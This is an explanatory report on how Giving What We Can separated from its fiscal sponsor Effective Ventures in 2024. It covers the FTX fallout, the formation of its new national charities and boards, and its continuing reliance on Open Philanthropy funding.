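# Giving What We Can's 2024 separation from Effective Ventures: governance and funding

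## Why was Giving What We Can part of Effective Ventures, and why did it leave?

Giving What We Can (GWWC), started in 2009, encourages people to give more to charity and to choose the charities where the money does the most good. It promotes the 10% Pledge, a public but not legally binding commitment to give at least 10% of income to effective charities until retirement, and runs an online platform for donating to charities and grantmaking funds. GWWC was among the earliest organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. For more than a decade, until 31 August 2024, it was legally a project of two charities, one in the UK and one in the US, together known as Effective Ventures (EV).

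### What EV did as fiscal sponsor

EV was GWWC's fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds the money and contracts of a project with no legal entity of its own and is legally responsible for it. In a common version described by the New Venture Fund, a large American sponsor, projects share the sponsor's legal and tax-exempt status.

In practice, EV held nearly everything. Anyone who donated through GWWC's website was legally donating to EV, and Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) of its parent's new name told donors they might see that name when they gave. In December 2023, Giving What We Can listed what would have to move to its new charities, including its brand, databases, website, files and contracts. EV also handled hiring, visas and payroll, which Effective Ventures' *Who we are* lists alongside accounting, compliance and grantmaking.

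EV also bore the legal risk. *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, which the two boards published in January 2023, explained that financial and legal problems fall on the charities because the projects are not separate entities. A claim arising from one project was therefore a claim against the charity that housed the others. EV had two charities for tax reasons, since British donors get Gift Aid relief only when they give to a charity established in the UK, and American law has its own requirements.

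GWWC still ran itself from day to day. Around the end of 2022, a member of its research team wrote online that GWWC raised the money for its own staff and costs, set its own strategy, hired its own staff and chose which charities to recommend. EV supplied finance, legal and HR support and a board of trustees, one of whom worked closely with GWWC's leader. But GWWC had these powers because EV delegated them. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024, the UK charity did not adopt a formal scheme setting out which powers its board delegated to project leaders until early 2023.

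This arrangement often suits a new project. The manager of a similar programme elsewhere argued on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that a project cannot get tax-exempt status from a contractor and has to join the sponsor legally, but can then start work without first finding an operations director, lawyers and accountants. Another participant replied that outside firms can take on most payroll and bookkeeping, and guessed that sponsorship saves fixed costs in the low tens of thousands of dollars. A saving of that size matters much less to an organisation with a budget in the millions, as GWWC had by 2023, than to a new project with three people.

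### From a joint entity to Effective Ventures

GWWC's tie to EV began as a partnership with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two projects wanted to share a legal entity. GWWC dates the entity's creation to 2011, as does Zach Robinson (2024) in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, written while he was chief executive of the US charity. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, says the UK company was incorporated on 23 February 2012 and registered as a charity on 20 November that year. The projects most likely agreed to combine in 2011 and completed the paperwork later.

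They called the new body the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name that caused years of confusion. The umbrella organisation soon took on conferences, support for local groups and the EA Forum, and the team doing that work was also known as CEA. So "CEA" could mean either the legal entity that housed GWWC or a project alongside GWWC inside that entity.

Until 2016, the umbrella was a federation of five largely autonomous teams, including GWWC. In August of that year, the EA Newsletter (2016) reported that GWWC, two other projects and the central team would merge into a single unit, while 80,000 Hours stayed autonomous. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) divided GWWC's work between two new divisions. The Giving What We Can Trust moved to community and outreach, and the research arm became an advisory service for wealthy donors under special projects. CEA remained only a fiscal sponsor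 for 80,000 Hours, but GWWC now shared CEA's management as well as its legal entity. CEA's *Fundraising 2017* described the result as a single team.

GWWC did not benefit from this. Luke Freeman, who took over as its head in 2020, later described it as "essentially on ice" from 2017 to 2020, and said that most of its relationships with donors had dried up or moved elsewhere during those years. His predecessor, Julia Wise, had led it alongside other duties at CEA. When they announced the handover, they presented it as a way to add capacity and focus. Wise wrote that GWWC deserved more time than she could give it, and that Freeman would return it to operating more independently while CEA kept providing operational and financial support. From 2020, GWWC had its own leadership again but remained inside the same legal entity.

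The umbrella organisation took the name Effective Ventures in September 2022. EV Ops, its operations team, said the board wanted to end confusion between the umbrella organisation and the CEA project within it. In its notice to donors, GWWC also cited the growing number of organisations in the group. The UK charity changed its name first and the US charity followed. Since then, the name CEA has referred only to the community-building project.

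### Arguments about money and control

The shared structure had critics well before the announcement of a separation. Around 2014, a prospective donor asked GWWC what would stop CEA from diverting a gift. The donor pointed out that CEA could leave the gift itself alone but give GWWC less of CEA's unrestricted money, charge it a bigger share of the common costs, or borrow its staff. A donation meant for GWWC would then in effect pay for something else.

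The respondent conceded part of this. Unrestricted money was going into a discretionary fund that the trustees could spend on emergencies, experiments and grants, and a gift to GWWC might make GWWC less likely to draw on that fund. The respondent thought the effect would be small, since GWWC would sooner go without one or two staff than ask for a bailout. GWWC also contributed to shared costs, paying half of the central budget in early 2014 and a smaller share as other projects joined.

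After the 2016 merger, CEA did the opposite of what this donor wanted. Asked whether people could still give to GWWC alone, its leadership said that "to a first approximation" it would refuse restricted donations, including those for GWWC. Donors could state preferences, which CEA would weigh in the aggregate. Its stated reason was that donations are never truly restricted anyway, which was more or less the donor's complaint. The policy did not last, and in the year to June 2024, about £27.9 million of the £30.5 million that the UK charity received in donations and grants was restricted.

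After the 2022 renaming, a critic objected on the EA Forum that one board had authority over GWWC, 80,000 Hours, CEA and several grantmaking funds, and claimed that the structure existed to give that board central control over the movement's strategy. The critic also complained that GWWC recommended funds housed in its own legal entity without disclosing the conflict of interest. Commenters found errors, and the critic corrected the post. GWWC did disclose the conflict, on a separate page about its evaluators. The critic also came to believe that the structure was meant to share operations and oversight, but still doubted that it was the right choice and that the projects had enough protection from interference or from one another's legal risks.

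The second version is the stronger criticism because it doesn't assume a bad motive. Five well-meaning trustees could still have too little time for a dozen projects, and a blameless project could still get caught up in another project's lawsuit. The defence was mostly practical. Freeman said he was thinking about steps towards independence but that critics badly underrated the difficulty. GWWC would need a new charity in each country, would have to cancel and restart every recurring donation, and might lose bequests. He estimated that many versions of the move would set GWWC back by one to two years.

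### What FTX's collapse did to EV

By then the risk of contagion had become real. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and a major funder of effective altruism, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a US court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. EV had close ties to FTX through two trustees. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of both EV charities, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm. Will MacAskill, a trustee of the UK charity, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. Both stepped back from every decision about FTX and resigned as UK trustees in 2023.

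EV was badly prepared. According to Robinson, it had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July and had no full-time counterpart at the US charity. Neither charity had a chief executive. In 2022, some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect spending unrestricted funds that nobody had allocated to them. GWWC's donor had worried about something similar eight years earlier, but this time it happened by accident rather than by the trustees' choice.

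The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the UK charity on 19 December 2022. In its May 2024 report, it found that the trustees had acted quickly, ring-fenced the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity held, and cooperated throughout. In a press release, the Charity Commission (2024) added that it had found no evidence of improper conduct, though it had not always been clear whether the two trustees with FTX ties were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. The report was more critical of the charity's systems. Trustees did not have to declare potential conflicts on joining until October 2022, and as income grew, the charity neither followed its financial procedures nor reviewed them regularly.

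Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, from December 2023, announced that the two charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's figure of $4,246,503 covers only the UK charity; the US charity paid the other $22.5 million or so. In a reply on *Habryka's quick takes*, a reader of the court filing put the part of the US sum earmarked for GWWC at about $750,000. EV said the settlement used only money from FTX or money whose original donors had agreed to this use, so gifts to individual projects did not pay for it. An investigation by the law firm Mintz, which EV commissioned, found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud.

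The more immediate effect on GWWC was a loss of control. Around the time of the crisis, EV's board told it to pause its giving-season campaigns, just when many people decide what to donate. Several forum readers were surprised because they had understood that GWWC set its own strategy. GWWC replied that this was a legal decision for the whole charity, and that a project in a sponsorship arrangement cannot consider only its own risk tolerance. One critic disagreed, arguing that lawyers can describe a risk, but weighing it against lost pledges is a management decision, which EV's board had made on GWWC's behalf. The critic seems to be right about what happened, even if the board had good reason to be cautious. GWWC acknowledged that the pause and the crisis together had cut pledges significantly.

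For some months, staff of every EV project also needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX. According to Robinson, a few projects wanted to speak, but any legal risk they took by doing so would have fallen on all the projects.

### The decision to separate

In November 2023 the UK trustees decided to move all of EV's projects into independent entities and to take on no new ones. EV announced the plan for both charities in December. According to Robinson, most of the projects wanted to leave, separate entities would stop one project's troubles from spreading to the rest, and a large pool of money attracts lawsuits. Robinson also says the boards were overstretched. They met for an hour twice a week for many months and still gave each project less attention than an ordinary charity's board would.

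GWWC announced its own departure the same month and gave four reasons. It wanted a structure and governance more closely aligned with its mission, better management of its own legal and reputational risks, more clarity and transparency to outsiders, and more control over its operational costs.

GWWC's situation in the preceding year clearly supports the first two reasons. EV housed more than ten initiatives, several with little connection to charitable giving, and GWWC had just spent a season under restrictions resulting from another organisation's bankruptcy. The third reason also has some support, since EV's boards had admitted to investing too little in transparency. The fourth is harder to assess because GWWC published no figures with the announcement, and independence would also mean paying for services whose costs EV had spread across many projects.

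The announcement does not mention FTX. Outsiders have inferred, with some justification, that FTX's collapse was the real cause. EV said that the events of the previous year had made the downsides of centralisation more salient. Freeman wrote in 2023 that general anxiety about effective altruism and EV after the collapse had put off some funders GWWC knew of, and probably others who had not told it. That alone would have given an organisation that depends on donors' trust a reason to leave.

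Still, GWWC said it had been considering the move "for quite some time", and greater independence had been part of Freeman's job since 2020. It is impossible to know whether GWWC would have sought full legal separation without the crisis, because his remark about thinking it over also dates from after the collapse. Once EV's boards had decided to release all their projects, GWWC would have had to leave anyway. On the EA Forum, GWWC said only that EV "has also been reconsidering" its plans. By then, though, GWWC had already registered its own US charity, so its preparations probably began before the trustees' decision in November.

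Other projects left at different times. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, completed its exit from the UK charity on 1 February 2024, seven months before GWWC. GWWC's original partner, 80,000 Hours (2025), announced its independence the following year.

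## How was the separation carried out, and who governs the organisation now?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) started setting up its new charities before it announced that it was leaving Effective Ventures (EV). It says it incorporated Giving What We Can USA Inc. (GWWC USA) in Delaware on 27 September 2023, more than a month before EV's UK trustees decided to release all their projects. It published a call for board members on 28 November and announced the separation on 13 December. By then it had also begun registering charities in the UK and Canada, and it expected most of the transition to take 12 months.

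### Moving out of EV one country at a time

GWWC needed more than one charity mainly for the same tax reasons as EV. A funding partner is GWWC's name for a registered charity that receives donations and makes grants under its brand in one country. GWWC says a donation made through its website goes first to the local funding partner, which has legal control of the money and then makes a grant to the programme the donor chose. Donors can switch to another country's partner to reach a programme the local one doesn't support, but they may lose tax relief on the gift.

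This arrangement made leaving more work because GWWC had to transfer the donation platform as well as its brand, contracts, data and website. The new charities also had to take on each charitable project and grantmaking fund that raised money on the platform. GWWC planned to finish this in each country before the switch.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) incorporated its British company, GWWC UK, on 25 January 2024. The company amended its articles in April, and the Charity Commission registered it on 23 April. The US operation separated first. For a time, GWWC's website described the UK operation as an Effective Ventures project, while GWWC USA was already a separate charity serving American donors.

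EV's UK charity ran GWWC up to and including 25 August 2024, according to a Giving What We Can notice for the Netherlands. The charity had a status there that made Dutch donors' gifts tax-deductible, and GWWC UK had to get its own Dutch registration to keep offering this. On 31 August, Giving What We Can (2024) announced that the spin-out was complete, about eight and a half months after announcing the plan. It reported that it was already processing gifts such as shares and cryptocurrency faster than before.

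EV also transferred the money it held for GWWC. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records a grant of £4.9 million to GWWC UK. Most of this was probably donations intended for other charities, because EV's fund for such donations fell from about £6.3 million to £65,000 over the same year.

GWWC still deals with EV as a separate organisation, and has kept its promise to continue raising money for programmes housed there. GWWC USA's 2024 tax return, republished by Siviq, a website with data on American nonprofits, lists about $1.2 million in grants to EV's US charity. The stated purposes of these grants match the grantmaking funds of EA Funds, which was then still an EV project. Four more projects left EV's UK charity between November 2024 and April 2025, and the charity's trustees expect to wind it down in 2026 or later.

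### What the boards are responsible for

GWWC replaced EV's trustees with a separate board for each of its own charities, which were at first in three countries and are now in two. When GWWC says it has its own board, it therefore means several boards, whose charities share a chief executive, a brand and a website.

Giving What We Can's *Apply to join our governance and advisory boards* (2023) lists the duties of these boards. Each must make sure that its charity obeys the law of its country, deal with strategy, local risks, finances and the management of the executive, and help oversee the international collaboration. In June 2024, GWWC added that the US board "will soon assume responsibility for international oversight", which suggests that it intended the US board to have more authority than the others, even though the boards would be legally separate.

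GWWC UK can legally pursue any charitable purpose its trustees choose, including education and the effectiveness of charities, according to its entry in the Charity Commission's register, *GIVING WHAT WE CAN UK*. The entry's summary of these purposes doesn't mention the 10% Pledge. EV's UK charity has a similarly open clause. GWWC had wanted governance more closely aligned with its mission, and got it by having trustees who oversee only one organisation. But the wording of the charity's purposes does little to hold future trustees to that mission.

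GWWC advertised the board seats as unpaid, remote roles taking about five hours a month. It wanted people with experience in areas such as finance, law, fundraising and charity evaluation, and considered a connection to GWWC desirable but not essential. The work seems to have taken longer, since the US tax return for 2024 lists three hours a week for each director, or about 13 hours a month. Such figures are usually rough estimates, and 2024 was unusual because the boards had to oversee the transfer and find a new chief executive.

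In the same call, GWWC described advisory boards that would have no legal responsibility, such as one for risk and legal matters and one for marketing and growth. At least one seems to have been formed, since GWWC's team page lists Andrew Sutton, a UK trustee, as a "Growth Advisory Board Member". The page lists no other member of that board and no other advisory board. GWWC probably carried out only some of this part of the plan, and there is no public sign that a risk and legal board ever met.

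### Who sits on the boards

The UK and US boards have five members each. Zuber Nosimohomed is the only person on both, so there are nine board members in total. GWWC's team page names the same nine people. The UK appointment dates below come from the Charity Commission's *Trustees GIVING WHAT WE CAN UK*, and the US roles come from the 2024 tax return.

| Person | GWWC UK | GWWC USA |
|---|---|---|
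| Zuber Nosimohomed | Chair, from 25 January 2024 | Director, from June 2024 |
| Habiba Banu | Trustee, from 25 January 2024 | |
| Matti Wilks | Trustee, from 11 June 2024 | |
| Peter Cockhill | Trustee, from 11 June 2024 | |
| Andrew Sutton | Trustee, from 9 July 2024; treasurer | |
| Seth Holoweiko | | Chair |
| Jeff Kaufman | | Secretary |
| Ben Cogan | | Treasurer, from September 2024 |
| Nick Fitz | | Director |

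The UK board reached its full size less than seven weeks before GWWC UK took over from EV. GWWC UK had only two trustees for its first four and a half months, and they handled its registration as a charity.

None of the three people who were trustees of EV's UK charity in the year after the transfer sits on either GWWC board, but GWWC still has ties to the rest of the effective altruism movement. In *Transparency*, GWWC acknowledges that its founders and board members have close relationships with many of the organisations it recommends and works with. The only example it gives is Will MacAskill, a GWWC founder who also founded 80,000 Hours. It does not list the ties of individual board members there.

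GWWC gives more detail about the ties of its chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers. He used to work at Founders Pledge, whose research GWWC has used in its recommendations, and he helps manage a Founders Pledge fund that people can donate to through GWWC's platform. GWWC USA reports that it keeps a log of directors' and officers' conflicts of interest and checks it every quarter and before any substantial transaction. This helps the board manage conflicts, but donors who want to know about a particular director's ties would need the log to be public.

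### Who appoints the boards, and how the charities work together

GWWC USA has no members or shareholders, and according to its tax return nobody outside the board has the power to elect directors, so the directors presumably choose their own successors. This is common among American charities, but it means people who have taken the 10% Pledge have no vote, even though GWWC often calls them members.

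It is less clear how independent the British charity is from the American one. Giving What We Can describes them as "separate charities that collaborate closely", and each makes its own decisions about grants. But GWWC USA reported on its tax return that it had a controlled entity, and its auditors examined consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of more than one organisation. In American tax law, controlling a nonprofit generally means being able to choose or remove most of its board, or having one's own representatives in most of the seats.

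The published data do not name the controlled entity. It is most likely GWWC UK, since Nosimohomed is the only American director on its board and GWWC had planned to give the US board international oversight. If so, the US directors can probably choose the UK trustees. The UK trustees would still have a legal duty to act in the interests of their own charity, so the US board could replace them but could not simply tell them how to spend the charity's money. EV had a similar arrangement in reverse until December 2022, with its UK charity as the sole member of its US charity, a position that normally includes the right to appoint the board.

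The entities coordinate day to day through shared staff. Hoeijmakers is chief executive of the whole organisation, and James Steijger, the chief operations officer, runs finance, compliance, grantmaking and operations across the entities. The US charity also seems to help fund the others. Its 2024 return lists grants of about $324,000 to a recipient in Europe and $20,000 to a recipient elsewhere in North America. The return gives the same purpose for both grants, which closely matches GWWC's own work, so the recipients were probably GWWC UK and its Canadian counterpart.

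### Choosing a new chief executive

On 10 September 2024, ten days after GWWC declared the spin-out complete, its directors and trustees announced that Luke Freeman would step down on 3 October after four years in charge (Giving What We Can, 2024). Freeman gave mostly personal reasons, and added that the end of the spin-out was a natural time to hand over. Hoeijmakers, who had filled in during Freeman's parental leave that year, became interim chief executive.

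The CEO search committee had members from all three boards: David Kozak from Canada, Matti Wilks from the UK, and Nick Fitz and Seth Holoweiko from the US. *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can* reports that the committee interviewed five final-stage candidates and consulted the boards, staff, partners and funders. In November 2024, the boards voted unanimously to appoint Hoeijmakers.

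This was a real change from 2020, when EV's boards and leaders at CEA helped choose Freeman. GWWC's own boards now made the decision, and they ran an open search even though they had a capable internal candidate. The committee consulted funders but did not explain how much weight it gave their views, which matters because GWWC has one dominant funder. Because the vote was unanimous, it is also unclear what would happen if the boards disagreed. GWWC's public description of its governance includes no procedure for that case, although a chief executive supported by only one board could hardly run the whole organisation.

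### The end of the wider network

In 2023, GWWC intended to expand into more countries, with local charities or partners adapting its work to local tax rules, languages and cultures. It gave up this plan less than eight months after leaving EV.

The Canadian charity got furthest. GWWC had set up the legal entity by June 2024, and it had a board of five by the following spring, but it was still waiting for the charitable status it needed to offer Canadians tax relief, its main purpose. GWWC also tried twice to recruit a leader for its Canadian work and made no offer either time. That April, GWWC announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it would stop the Canadian work, since its new strategy focused on the 10% Pledge worldwide and on its two largest markets, the US and the UK. Canadians could already give tax-efficiently through another platform, RC Forward, or directly to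 charities registered in Canada.

The Canadian entity was close to approval but had no role in GWWC's plans, so its board considered winding it up, leaving it dormant, or handing it to people who would run an independent successor. The entity was eventually approved, and its page on the Canadian donation website CanadaHelps, *Giving What We Can Canada*, lists it as a charity registered with the Canada Revenue Agency. GWWC never opened the entity to donors on its own platform.

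In Australia, GWWC relied on two existing charities, Effective Altruism Australia and a sister charity for environmental causes, to receive donations from its Australian users so that they could claim tax deductions. According to Giving What We Can's *Our Partnership Approach in Australia*, one charity handled global health and the other climate change, and the platform could process a payment to only one charity at a time, so a donor who wanted to support both causes had to check out twice.

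GWWC also licensed its brand to Effective Altruism Australia, which employed three members of GWWC's team on a grant from GWWC. The partnership ended on 30 June 2025, the last day of the Australian tax year, and GWWC now sends Australian donors directly to its former partners. GWWC discloses that Grace Adams, its former head of marketing, became chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia in 2025. GWWC no longer licenses its brand to new partners by default, which leaves its British and American charities as the core of the organisation.

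### A different choice at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, GWWC's original partner, also ended up with two entities when it left EV in spring 2025, but both are in the UK and it divided its work between them by function. It explained that a nonprofit company runs its website, podcast, job board and advising, while a registered charity handles donations. It chose this structure because some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, didn't fit within a charity's scope. GWWC didn't have this problem, and its two charities do much the same work for donors in different countries.

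The boards of 80,000 Hours also have more visible links to EV and its main funder, Open Philanthropy. *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists Anna Weldon, a former EV board member and CEA's chief operating officer, as a member of both boards. Alex Lawsen, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board of the operating company.

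## Who pays for Giving What We Can, and does it depend less on Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy has been the largest funder of Giving What We Can (GWWC). This grantmaker mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. GWWC said in 2023 that it wanted to rely less on Open Philanthropy, though this wasn't one of the four reasons it gave for leaving Effective Ventures (EV). The public record doesn't show that it has reduced its reliance. Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 and 2024 were large enough to cover about four-fifths of GWWC's costs over three years, and the second largest of them came after GWWC left EV.

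### What the accounts contain

Operating funds, which pay for GWWC's own staff and work, are a small part of the money that goes through its charities. Most of the rest is donations that the charities pass on to other organisations. The UK figures below come from the Charity Commission's register, and the US figures from the tax return republished by Siviq.

| | GWWC USA, 2024 | GWWC UK, 25 January to 31 December 2024 |
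|---|---|---|
| Income | $27.89 million | £8.78 million |
| Total spending | $6.77 million | £0.64 million |
| Grants (part of spending) | $5.94 million | £0.40 million |
| Other spending | $0.83 million | £0.24 million |
| Net assets at year end | $21.89 million | £8.14 million |

GWWC UK reported £8.78 million in income and spent 7% of it, but much of that income came from EV, so the total doesn't show how much GWWC raised. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded its £4.9 million grant to GWWC UK in the year to June 2025. If all of it arrived by December 2024, which seems likely because GWWC UK took over in August, it made up 56% of the new charity's income.

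Like most of that grant, the other £3.9 million or so of GWWC UK's income was probably donations meant for other charities. Much of it probably came in the last four months of the year, when many people give, and GWWC UK had not passed most of it on by 31 December.

EV's accounts also show that GWWC had little operating money left in the UK charity by the time it moved. EV's separate fund for GWWC's operating costs fell from £1.5 million in July 2023 to £86,761 a year later, although GWWC spent only about £602,000 from it. Most of the rest of the fall comes from an entry for negative income of £822,337. EV deducts charges for shared services from its projects' income, but those charges probably don't explain the whole amount, because EV's central fund took in only £1.4 million in total that year.

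GWWC USA's return is harder to interpret because the public version withholds donors' names. The $27.4 million it reports in contributions may include a transfer from EV's US charity, donations for other charities, and grants for GWWC's own work. The return also lists $20.2 million in net assets without donor restrictions. That figure probably includes platform donations that GWWC USA had not yet passed on, so GWWC's own reserves are probably smaller.

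Some operating costs also appear in the return as grants. About $402,000 went abroad to promote effective giving, including $58,306 for work in Australia and the payments that probably went to GWWC's sister charities. Including the $827,000 it spent directly, GWWC USA put about $1.2 million toward its own mission, less than a twentieth of its income.

### The 50% limit and the shortfall in 2023

In a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, Giving What We Can (GWWC) said that Open Philanthropy's policy was to pay for no more than 50% of the budget of an organisation like GWWC. GWWC didn't want a single funder to have such a large share either. It still had to raise about £2.4 million by that December to fund its work, including its international programmes, until March 2025. In the long run, it hoped to have enough small and large donors to need much less money from institutions.

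In a later appeal, *GWWC is funding constrained (and prefers broad-base support)*, Giving What We Can asked for help funding a baseline budget of $2.1 million. It expected to start 2024 $300,000 to $900,000 short of that (about 14% to 43%), and further short of what it needed to expand. In the comments, it added that Open Philanthropy also wanted its own share of GWWC's funding to fall over time.

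A 50% limit encourages a charity to find other donors, since every extra dollar it spends requires 50 cents from someone else. But the limit doesn't make the charity independent, because if GWWC lost a funder that paid for half its budget, it would have to make deep cuts or spend its reserves.

One forum reader proposed that Open Philanthropy commit three years in advance to a formula tying its grants to how much GWWC raised elsewhere and from how many donors. GWWC's supporters would then help decide how much it got, and GWWC could plan further ahead. The reader acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might give somewhat more or less than it would have chosen, but thought a well-designed formula could keep the difference small. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its 2024 grants don't mention such a formula.

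### How much Open Philanthropy has given

Open Philanthropy has published at least four grants to GWWC.

| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $600,000 |
| February 2023 | $2,361,905 |
| February 2024 | $785,000 |
| November 2024 | $2,200,000 |

Good Ventures' *Giving What We Can — General Support (February 2024)* (2024) and Open Philanthropy's page on the November grant both describe the money as general support, so GWWC could spend it on any part of its work. This gives the funder less influence than funding particular projects would, though it can still decide not to renew.

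The three grants from 2023 and 2024 total $5.35 million. GWWC's costs for those two years plus its 2025 budget come to about $6.63 million, so the grants equal about 81% of that total. This is well above the 50% limit, which would have allowed about $3.3 million.

The 81% may not be Open Philanthropy's actual share, because the published descriptions don't give the period each grant was meant to cover, and GWWC may have put some of the money into reserves. If the November 2024 grant was for two years, for example, half of it would pay for 2026, and the share for 2023 to 2025 would fall to about 64%. The share would be 50% if GWWC used about $2 million of the $5.35 million outside those three years. Open Philanthropy may also have applied its limit to a larger budget that included expansion or reserves, or made an exception. Other donors' contributions are also unknown, and GWWC could have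 received a lot from them and saved it.

Even so, the grants give little reason to think that Giving What We Can relied less on Open Philanthropy after the separation. The February 2024 grant was about 37% of that year's baseline budget, but the November grant was nearly three times as large and exceeded that budget. A later grant under the Coefficient Giving name, or a large gift from another donor, would change this assessment.

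GWWC USA's tax return shows that it was owed $1.74 million in pledges and grants at the end of 2024. This could be the unpaid part of the November grant, though the return doesn't identify who owed it. The return also includes a test of whether a charity has broad public support. For this test, GWWC USA added up whatever each private donor had given beyond 2% of the charity's total support in 2023 and 2024. The sum was $223,560, which implies that no individual, company or private foundation gave it more than about $800,000 over the two years.

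This does not rule out a $2.2 million grant, because the test ignores gifts that arrive through other public charities, such as the sponsors of donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors and grant it out on their advice. Open Philanthropy's grant may have come that way, or GWWC USA may not have recorded all of it as income in 2024. The test also compares each gift with all of the charity's support, including donations meant for other charities, so GWWC USA could pass easily while relying on one funder for most of its operating costs.

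The 2024 accounts don't show whether GWWC depends less on Open Philanthropy than it did. Accounts for 2025, GWWC's first full year of independence, would help only if they separated operating income from other donations and identified the main funders.

### Attempts to find other donors

In 2023, Giving What We Can said it received about $1,200 a month in recurring gifts from smaller donors. That is about $14,400 a year, or less than 1% of its baseline budget for 2024. A small number of other donors had each given more than $10,000 for operations. In its appeal that year, it asked for more regular small gifts and multi-year commitments from larger donors, so that it could spend its time raising money for other charities.

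GWWC's best funding opportunity is probably its donation platform. By late 2023, donors could tick a box to add 10% to their donation for GWWC's own work. GWWC expected to process more than $25 million in 2024. If every donor ticked the box, this would raise more than $2.5 million, which GWWC said could cover almost all its costs. Even if many donors declined, an average tip of about 4% would have covered half of the baseline budget.

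GWWC still regards tips as important. Its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) describes voluntary tips as a source of sustainable funding as the platform grows, and lists this among the reasons for making the platform more central to GWWC's work. GWWC hopes the platform will support more than $100 million a year in grants by the end of 2028. An average tip of 1% on that amount would bring in about $1 million a year. The strategy doesn't include a figure for current tips, so it is unclear how much of GWWC's budget they cover.

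In December 2023, GWWC also announced a funding match for its operations. A match can persuade new people to give, but a large donor often provides the matching money, so the total raised can overstate how much the donor base has widened. GWWC's transparency page gives no amounts for this campaign or any other source of operating money. It names Open Philanthropy as the largest funder so far and lists members, other individuals and foundations as other funders.

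Interest may matter more than any of these efforts. GWWC USA earned about $541,000 in investment income in 2024, presumably on donations it was holding before passing them on. That is about a quarter of GWWC's baseline budget for the year. The tax return doesn't show how GWWC USA used the money, but if GWWC keeps it for operations, it has a substantial source of income that doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy or on asking donors for tips. This income would shrink if interest rates fell or if GWWC passed donations on faster.

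GWWC has found it harder to attract other institutions. It recommends charities in several causes, including global health, animal welfare and reducing catastrophic risks, and a funder interested in only one of these may place little value on the money it raises for the others. In 2023, GWWC said it would welcome more funders that were open to several causes and willing to support organisations that raise money for others. Meta Charity Funders, a network of donors to such organisations, seems to fit that description, but it is unclear how much, if anything, it has given GWWC. GWWC also thought some donors assumed it was already well funded because it was well known within effective altruism.

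### Money GWWC refuses and money it gives away

Giving What We Can doesn't accept funding from evaluators and grantmakers whose recommendations it uses, such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, because it thinks accepting it could undermine trust in its advice. This policy has made fundraising harder. When Giving What We Can mentioned the policy in its 2023 appeal, a reader assumed that it was refusing money from Open Philanthropy. It replied that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

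The policy removes an obvious conflict of interest, since GWWC assesses evaluators before deciding whose advice to follow. But an indirect conflict remains because, as GWWC acknowledges on its transparency page, Open Philanthropy also funds many of those evaluators. GWWC also probably relies on Open Philanthropy more than it otherwise would, because it refuses money from several of the institutions most likely to support it.

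Another large institutional funder, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, gave GWWC money in 2022, but GWWC reported the following year that this had been returned. It said that, apart from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, most of its money had come from individuals and small foundations, such as family foundations.

GWWC also limits its operating reserves. Its excess-funding policy sets the limit at the amount that would last two years without further operating income. If reserves stay above that level for at least a month, GWWC must give away the excess. The research team recommends recipients and the chief executive approves them, with board approval also required for amounts above $50,000. Recipients can include the programmes and funds GWWC supports, or similar organisations that could use the money better.

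EV's UK charity instead set a minimum, requiring reserves of at least six months' operating costs. GWWC's two-year maximum should reassure donors who worry about adding to a pile of unused cash, but it also prevents GWWC from building an endowment large enough to free it from its funders. If Open Philanthropy stopped giving, two years of reserves should still be enough time to look for other funders or reduce costs gradually, provided GWWC has built up that much. The definition counts only operating reserves and excludes income not yet received, so neither the $20 million classed as unrestricted nor the $1.74 million still owed to GWWC USA shows how long its reserves would last.

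### Is a wider base worth the effort?

GWWC has two main reasons to want more funders, and one is impartiality. People use its recommendations partly because they expect it to compare causes and evaluators fairly, and Open Philanthropy has its own views on which causes deserve money. In the discussion of the 2023 appeal, one reader asked for more detail about GWWC's funding to judge its impartiality, though they said they thought it was impartial. Nobody there gave an example of Open Philanthropy influencing a recommendation. The concern is more about what GWWC might avoid doing without being asked, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

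Leaving EV removed one link between GWWC and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Eli Rose, a trustee of EV's UK charity, works at Open Philanthropy and, according to the charity's accounts, has significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about several EV projects. Open Philanthropy provided about £7.1 million of the £11.2 million that the charity received in donations and grants in the year to June 2025. None of EV's trustees joined GWWC's boards, so GWWC's governance has become more independent of Open Philanthropy than its funding has.

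The other reason is exposure to one funder's decisions. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to expand into new causes in the near term. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees lost support as a result, and Open Philanthropy apologised to them for the surprise. It also warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. EV's UK charity had expected Open Philanthropy to give ample warning before ending support for a project, but Open Philanthropy can't give more warning than it gets from its own funders.

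This decision doesn't appear to have hurt GWWC, since it received $2.2 million later that year. But GWWC had no control over the process that led to the funding, and performing well would not have protected it if Good Ventures had decided to leave GWWC's field.

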